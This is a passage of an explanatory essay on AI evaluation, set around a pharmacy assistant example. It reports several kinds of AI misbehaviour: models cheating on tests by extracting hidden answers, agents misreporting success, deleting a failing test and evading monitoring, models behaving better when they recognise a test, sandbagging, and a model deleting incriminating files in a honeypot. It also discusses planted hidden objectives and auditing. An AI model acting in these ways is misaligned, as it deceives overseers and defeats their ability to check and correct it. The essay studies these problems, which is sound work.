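An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or safe, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in about 63% of batches of 10,000 safe answers. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

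Angell and colleagues reduce the work with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a direction to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample answers from the copy, then weight each harmful one to correct for how much more often the copy produces it:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [P_original(answer) / P_copy(answer)] × harmful

where k is the number of answers and "harmful" is 1 or 0. Suppose the pharmacy's model gives a certain lethal answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe copy gives it once in 10. In 500 tries, the copy will give it about 50 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which is right. The original would probably not have given the answer at all in 500 tries.

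On benchmarks of misuse and of faults such as flattery, these estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, so the supplier would have to run it. It also works well only if the copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the copy almost never produces, a few hundred samples will probably miss it. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several powers of ten, so an accurate figure for one message doesn't reliably predict the risk of another. Angell and colleagues therefore measure many messages and extrapolate, much as Jones and colleagues do.

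Evaluators can also use optimisation to search for the worst message directly. Jones and colleagues point out that the search may find a string so bizarre that no user would ever send it, or may miss a failure that users will find. Such a string is a false alarm if the pharmacy is worried about accidents, but not if it is worried about attackers who can run the same search.

### Evidence that doesn't come from testing

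If testing can't provide enough confidence, some of it has to come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini judged that the usual sources, including simple design, small changes to a trusted product and mathematical proof, each help but even together fall well short of the most demanding requirements for complex software. Engineers can often test a physical part under more stress than it will meet in use and infer that it will survive normal conditions. This doesn't work for software, because an unusual combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail. A proof covers all inputs, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

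In 2011 they clarified what proof and careful design can show. Such evidence does little to show whether a program fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million, but it can raise the probability that the program has no faults of a given kind. This is most plausible for very small programs, such as the few lines of code that could in principle make up some nuclear protection systems.

The pharmacy's dose-checking software might be like that, though a language model is nothing like it. The software looks up a limit and compares the dose with it, and a programmer can examine every path through the code. If the code is correct, no dose above the limit will get past it, even in reply to a message that nobody tested. For this one failure, reading the code gives stronger evidence than a million clean answers. The software can't catch wrong doses within the limit, so the pharmacy still needs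 statistics for those.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggested accepting a less demanding requirement early in a system's life and deciding openly how much risk to tolerate. The pharmacy could begin with 1,000 questions a day and have two pharmacists read every answer before it goes out. If they found nothing dangerous, the pharmacy would have the 300,000 clean answers its limit requires after 300 days. Replacing the model would restart the count.

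## Do results hold outside the test?

The pharmacy's 300,000 clean answers would support its limit only if the assistant keeps answering patients as it answered those in the count. That is a fair assumption when the answers went to real patients. But most evaluations happen before release, on questions that evaluators wrote or collected, so someone has to argue that the results carry over to real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts from many countries, describes an "evaluation gap" because tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

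Results can fail to hold outside the test because the test differs from actual use, because the model gets its score without doing the task, or because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### One model, two interfaces

Evaluators usually test a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions and collect the answers. Most people use a chat page, where the developer may add instructions, filters and web search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They took 401 questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (on social bias) and SafetyBench (on safety). With web search off, they asked each question three times through the API and three times through the ChatGPT page. They then repeated this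 with web search on, collecting 4,812 answers in total within a week.

| Share of correct answers | API | ChatGPT page |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between interfaces are 2 to 4 points, about as large as the gap between the manager's two candidate models. The gaps on BBQ could be due to chance, but the ones on SafetyBench probably aren't. Search lowered every score, by as much as 8 points, and on SafetyBench it changed which interface scored higher. A manager who tested one supplier's model with search and another's without it could easily choose the wrong one.

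Other differences don't show up in the accuracy figures. When the model got the same question three times in the same setting, it changed its answer on 6% to 21% of questions. With search on, the web pages cited by the API and the chat page overlapped by only about 4%. Refusals were also inconsistent. The model refused to answer only six times, on four questions, and it refused three of those questions in just one try out of three. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That's right, but six refusals are too few to show how often this happens.

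The audit covers only one company's product, used without logging in. The accuracy gaps it found are small enough that an API score is still a reasonable first estimate for the chat page. The pharmacy can easily avoid the problem by testing the finished assistant through the screen patients will use, with the same search settings.

### Answers about behaviour

SafetyBench also has a problem that a different interface wouldn't fix. Like many tests, it describes a situation in a few lines and asks the model to judge it or say what it would do. Another test casts the model as a babysitter and asks whether it would expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are a poor guide to the behavior of agents, which are language models inside software that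 feeds them information and carries out their commands.

The main example is a model that learns its developer is about to replace it. The questionnaire version sets out the facts, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. An agent would get the same news in one email among others about lunch plans, office gossip and a fire-safety policy. It would have to notice that the email mattered, and could respond in any way its tools allowed. Its actions would then change what it saw next.

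Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that whether answers predict actions is an open empirical question. Psychologists face the same question when they ask people how outgoing they are, and they settle it by checking the answers against behaviour. The pharmacy can test the assistant's behaviour directly. If it asks the assistant whether it would ever give a child's dose without knowing the child's weight, the assistant will very likely write that it wouldn't. The pharmacy would learn more by sending a long, rambling message that leaves out the weight and checking whether the assistant gives a dose.

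### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks require the model to act, but an automatic test may still not measure what users care about. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, examined this for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports with hidden tests, in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Most of the fixes had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

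Maintainers can be too strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points), and maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark.

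Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored a project's conventions, and this benchmark was never presented as a test of tidiness. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't properly fix the bug, so accepting them was an error in the benchmark.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises after feedback. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but that finding depended on which models were in the analysis.

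The hidden tests can also reject correct fixes, as OpenAI's audits found. OpenAI explains that people on the original projects discussed a change at length and then wrote tests for that particular change, not for every possible solution. METR found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of the 27 bug reports it checked, and allowing for such errors barely altered its result. But 27 is a small sample, and OpenAI's audit concentrated on harder problems.

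Results on a newer benchmark show a similar gap between partial and complete success. According to menow.fr's *Créer une application avec l’IA*, Co-Design Bench tests ten models on 273 requests to modify an app, drawn from real sessions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met about 70% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. The benchmark favours difficult requests, so these results don't give the failure rate for ordinary use. Still, an ordering app that doesn't save orders is of little use, even if most of its buttons work.

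A mismatch between test and use is a smaller problem for comparing models than for assurance. The models may still rank in the same order, as they did when Epoch corrected FrontierMath, but the chief pharmacist needs to know how often the assistant will fail with patients.

### Scoring without doing the task

Sometimes a model finds a way to get credit for work it hasn't done. This made it almost impossible for METR to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

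A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. METR fits a curve to such results, which in simplified form is

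P(success) = σ(β(log H − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, β is the slope and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. This is the capability formula from item response theory again, with log H as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. A horizon of 11 hours means that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours. The model itself may need far less time.

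METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested with the same agent software, so the model's result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

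| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scorer. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which makes the interval extremely wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

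METR nevertheless judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication because it drew on confidential information. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

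Cheating does the most harm when scores are used to compare or improve models. If a rival had a time horizon of 30 hours and hardly ever cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well behind it under METR's usual rule and far ahead under either of the other two rules. A developer who tunes a model to raise a score that rewards cheating will also tend to keep changes that encourage cheating. But for someone looking for failures, a cheating attempt is useful because it shows what the model is inclined to do when a shortcut is available.

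Evaluators can respond by closing the loopholes, reading the model's attempts and publishing the score under each counting rule, as METR did. The test itself may also cause some of the cheating, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects the rate. The AI company Gray Swan now directly measures *reward hacking*, or exploiting gaps in a scoring system. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

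Such low rates are encouraging only if the models behave as well when they don't think anyone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on this, using a task that offers a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line was added stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but an evaluator who saw only the 7% would have badly misjudged Fable 5.2.

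### How evaluators measure test recognition

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the simplest way to measure awareness is to search this reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". A person or another language model reads the transcripts and marks those that contain such a remark. The share of marked transcripts is the rate of stated, or "verbalised", awareness.

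The rate at which a model says it is being tested can mislead in both directions, because a model may recognise a test without saying so or suspect one during real work. The rate is more informative when compared with the rate in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined both for six OpenAI models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models said they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. For every model, such a statement was at least 2.4 times as likely in a test (57.0 divided by 23.5). The models therefore did better than chance at telling tests from real use, though they raised many false alarms.

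Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, often describe the trend without giving a comparable number. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 describes awareness and reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an outside group, Neo Research, found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

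A model that states less often that it suspects a test doesn't necessarily recognize fewer tests. Claude Opus 4.6 stated its suspicions less often than Opus 4.5, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. For Claude Opus 4.8, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, stated awareness rose while an automated audit suggested a fall, and Anthropic trusted the first measure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* notes that the models judging the transcripts come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions.

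Anthropic also uses readings of a model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema objects that the card doesn't give the direction or size of the change. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looked.

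### What recognition does to a measurement

Recognition matters most for tests of propensity, because they are meant to show what a model tends to do in ordinary use. Suppose that when parents leave out a child's weight, the pharmacy's assistant guesses a dose 2% of the time with real patients, but only 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test messages and behaves normally on the rest, evaluators will on average observe a rate of

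0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%

The true rate is more than three times as high. With 10,000 test messages, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 0.7%, so the evaluators would confidently rule out the true rate.

Recognition can also make a model look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often the six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected them less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 points according to Infobae.

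The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this, since a warning that appears mid-task can look like a prompt injection. Models that correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting prompt injection succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they ignored the warning on purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen altered the instructions, telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but the success rate rose substantially when they named the right objective and fell substantially when they named the wrong one.

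This may also explain the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line mentioned a benchmark of "agent behaviour" and so hinted at the objective. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases with real ones only approximately, and they studied six models from their own company. Even so, their experiment makes it hard to justify any fixed correction to test results, such as assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour.

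Tests of capability are less exposed, because a model that recognises a test and tries its best still shows what it can do. The exception is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because people instructed it to, or of its own accord, for example to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. A low score would then not be evidence of inability, which would undermine inability arguments such as the one in the cyberattack template.

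A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested weakens assurance most, particularly any argument that the model is trustworthy, because that argument depends on how the model behaves when nobody is checking. It also weakens the evidence from searches that find no failures. A failure that has been reproduced still counts as evidence, though evaluators should check whether the artificial setting provoked it.

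METR interprets GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in a similar way. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies, because the misbehaviour was blatant and OpenAI's monitoring also found incidents. METR might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Bringing tests closer to use

One response is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from the same point. The test then has roughly the same mix of questions as real use, and fewer of the artificial details that reveal it is a test. The pharmacy could do the same with last month's messages each time its supplier offered a new model.

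Agents are harder to test this way, because a new model may run commands that the old one never ran, and the recording has no response to them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a second language model makes up the missing responses from a snapshot of the files and the recorded commands. Any inconsistency can reveal the simulation, and newer models are better at noticing, so the same test may look artificial to them. Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once the new model exists.

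Evaluators can also build tests from past incidents. After finding failures in a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI turned them into evaluations and found that better scores on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is more useful evidence than a test looking realistic, because it links a change in the score to a change in behaviour outside the test.

A second response is to check the test against deployment data, as Hsu and Arnesen did, with blind marking where possible. The pharmacy could mix answers from the test with answers to real patients, remove anything that reveals which is which, and have a pharmacist mark them all by the same standard. If the assistant guesses missing weights four times as often with patients as in the test, the pharmacy knows roughly how much the test underestimates this error for this model. OpenAI reports that models with better scores on its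 warnings test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

Neither comparison is possible for a model that nobody has used yet, so some of the evidence has to come after release. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent announced that it had finished converting a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. Each of these groups is about 170 sessions, enough to study how such failures happen.

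Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI points out that monitors miss some misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. Changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare models. Most seriously, a failure in use can hurt someone before anyone measures it. That is a strong reason for the pharmacy to start slowly and check every answer before a patient sees it.

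## Does looking inside add evidence that testing cannot?

The pharmacy cannot compare its assistant's test answers with the answers patients get until patients are using it. An evaluator who can read the model's internal activity might find a hidden tendency before then, perhaps even one that the model conceals in every test.

Suppose someone at the supplier has trained the model to favour one manufacturer's painkillers and to deny doing so. Two evaluators each have a week to find this out. The black-box evaluator can only send messages and read the replies, while the white-box evaluator can also read and change the model's activations. The value of the extra access is whatever the white-box evaluator finds that the black-box evaluator would have missed. The access could even make the evaluation worse, because studying activations leaves less time to ask the model about painkillers.

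### Auditing games

Researchers study this with *auditing games*, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it.

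The result shows that people can uncover a concealed objective. It shows less about which tools they need, because a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the search with different tools. The game also included no models without a concealed objective, so it couldn't measure how often a team would report one that wasn't there.

An AI agent can start each search afresh, so Sheshadri and colleagues used one in place of human teams. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They trained each behaviour in through either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models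 not to confess, which produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each search, and the search counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues a piece of text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
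| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The investigator writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts. The three most successful tools are all black-box. They probably work because the model learned to hide its secret when answering as an assistant, but not when writing as someone else. Without the helper, these tools added nothing, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the searches where it was available.

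The five white-box tools, which include sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, helped only on the models that were easiest to audit:

| Training data | Training against confession | Average change in success with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

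In the last group, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

How much white-box tools helped varied with the behaviour. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 searches by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed the investigator to features about AI governance. But prefilling with a helper found it in 15 of 16. No white-box tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. User sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 searches on the models with weaker training against confession, because those models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. An evaluator at the pharmacy could likewise have the assistant write patients' messages and see whether the messages keep mentioning one brand.

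AuditBench's results favour testing, but the comparison isn't quite equal, because the best black-box tools had a helper to use them properly. The tools that read activations ran on 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour reserved for certain users. A more capable investigator might also make better use of these tools. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant behaviours may leave traces in a model that are unusually easy to read. White-box tools could therefore do worse on a tendency that nobody planted.

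Earlier experiments in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) support the same conclusion. The researchers trained models to know a secret word, follow a coded instruction or assume the user's gender, and to deny it. When a prompt demanded the secret directly, starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" exposed the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also helped, but less. One reason is that activations only reveal what the model is computing at the time, and a model can refuse to answer without using the secret.

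### When testing fails too

White-box methods might look better on models that black-box tests can't catch. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed. At least one of those two imitated a weaker model's answers. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

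After 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed a sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers. Probes for deception correctly identified one sandbagger on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judged them significantly more effective than the black-box methods. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which positive results to trust.

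The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought the sandbagging models up to their full ability. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate. The training result is still useful for an inability argument, because an evaluator can train a model briefly and then score it to see how dangerous it could be, without deciding whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be harder to elicit full performance this way from models that underperform for reasons of their own.

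This approach requires access to the model's weights, or at least permission to train it, but the auditor doesn't have to interpret the model's internals. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a related method, in which an auditor trains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviours even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared the method properly with other auditing methods. Still, an outside evaluator may have good reason to ask for the weights even if interpretability turns out to add little.

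### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

The best-known negative result about interpretability is Google DeepMind's *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect users with harmful intent. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar messages than an ordinary probe, which might rely on chance patterns in the training data.

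They trained the detectors on about 4,000 messages, some with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 messages from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capitals.

- The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar messages.
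- A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training messages.
- A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of message but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- An ordinary probe did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information.

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of fundamental work on autoencoders, though it still expects them to be useful for investigating puzzling failures.

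*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Autoencoder probes occasionally performed best, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers at first, and that the advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

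These studies favour ordinary probes over sparse autoencoders as detectors. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring. But both methods read a model's activations, so comparing them doesn't show whether looking inside adds anything to testing. To show that, a probe would also have to beat a language model that reads the same messages.

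The pharmacy's evaluator could label examples and train a probe to spot harmful requests, but wouldn't think to train one for a secret preference among painkillers. Autoencoders need no labels, so researchers hoped they would reveal problems nobody suspected. Smith and colleagues had one such success. Their autoencoder revealed that the harmful and harmless messages in their data differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned that difference instead of the harm. They cleaned the data before the comparison, which helped the ordinary probe, but they think they could have found the problem without an autoencoder.

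### Plausible signals that mislead

Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem in an early draft. Their white-box tools revealed the secret word very well, but only because the training data contained little else, so the model's activations were always biased towards the word. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools lost most of their advantage.

Changing activations can also create false evidence. In AuditBench, models under honesty steering often confessed to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. A confession under steering seems like strong evidence to anyone who doesn't know how often models confess falsely.

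Even a correct signal can fail to help if the investigator doesn't follow it up. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible coding problems by writing programs that return the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features closely related to this cheating, about the input and output formats of programming contests. But the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. The same thing happened with black-box evidence, so this is partly a weakness of the investigator.

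### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment that would be hard to reproduce without looking inside the model. Before release, the model almost never misbehaved in tests, but it often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well because it recognised the tests.

The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers computed the other four from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then repeated the tests while pushing the activations away from one of these directions at every token.

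The main test consisted of 100 *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems nobody will notice. In one, the model can delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when the system keeps no log.

| Test | Normal runs that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
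| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong enough push might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also pushed the model along ten random autoencoder features with the same strength. This produced no misaligned actions. Even at its worst, the altered model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots.

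The 9% result is imprecise, since nine failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5% to 16%. It is also probably too high because it is the largest of 14 results, just as choosing the best of 20 wordings inflated the engineers' score. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the push by hand to get the largest effect that didn't garble the model's answers.

The push may also have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. The altered model deleted the incriminating files without its usual reasoning about right and wrong, so the push may simply have impaired its thinking. A direction that seems to represent testing might also partly represent ethical behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because neither the sentences nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

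A feature's label also does not show what the feature does. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but the model still never misbehaved when some of them were suppressed. A researcher relying only on the labels would have expected all 14 to restrain the model. In 1,000 unaltered responses from an earlier version, four of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

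The experiment provides evidence that would be hard to get by testing alone. A black-box evaluator can make the scenario more realistic, but that changes the scenario as well as whether the model recognizes it as a test. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggests editing the model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it isn't in a test. This comes closer to changing only the recognition, but it can't easily remove a suspicion the model hasn't written down. In the deleted-files case, the model's original answer hadn't mentioned a test, yet suppressing the recognition changed what the model did.

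Even so, the evidence comes from repeating a behavioural test, and the internal change only creates a new test condition. The evidence also doesn't show that the model was scheming, since, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might remind a model of its principles.

Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used attribution graphs, autoencoder features and a second language model trained to describe activations. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests again modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions, according to the card as quoted by thezvi. Anthropic suggested that the model might be easier to misuse in practice than in tests. It also offered a less worrying explanation, that the model recognises misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, and would do the same with real users. thezvi adds that the intervention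 reduced the model's stated awareness of tests but had little effect on its unstated awareness. If so, the altered model may still have recognised many of the tests.

Researchers can check the method on a model whose behaviour in and out of tests they already know. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to be aware of evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the model's activations made it act more as it would in real use. Such methods are increasingly needed. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

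### Can behaviour settle motive?

The case for looking inside rests on more than these experiments. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish two models that act alike under test. Imagine that one pharmacy model always recommends the most suitable painkiller, while another does so only when something suggests a test. If every test gives that hint, the two models produce any set of test answers with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is

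P(answers | always suitable) / P(answers | suitable only in tests) = 1

and stays at 1 after a million questions. The hint can be subtle, such as a slight regularity in how evaluators phrase their questions. The argument also covers a model that has no plan at all and merely learned to respond differently to exam-like questions.

Realistic tests weaken this argument because some may lack the hint, and on those the two models would eventually answer differently. But the evaluator can't easily be sure which tests those are, and a capable model may notice hints that people miss.

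One argument that evaluators need to examine a model's internals is that its computations are presumably harder to fake than its words. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability discusses a related problem, jailbreaks, which developers can now discover only by trial and error. Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks.

Nanda once held this view and now rejects it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that people apply a strict standard to testing but not to interpretability, which has equally deep problems. Interpretability tools make errors, and nobody knows how much of a model we would need to understand to rule out deception. Nanda doubts that either approach can produce highly reliable safeguards for systems much smarter than people, and he tentatively defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping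 a catastrophe. He admits that a research breakthrough could overturn this forecast.

He still wants to use interpretability, because its mistakes may differ from those of testing. Suppose tests miss 30% of deceptive models and a probe misses 60%. If the misses are independent, only 18% of deceptive models escape both. If the probe catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, it adds nothing. Using both also produces more false alarms. If tests wrongly flag 5% of honest models and the probe wrongly flags 10%, together they would wrongly flag 14.5%, again assuming independence. Evaluators would need to check that assumption, as with the separately written versions of aircraft software.

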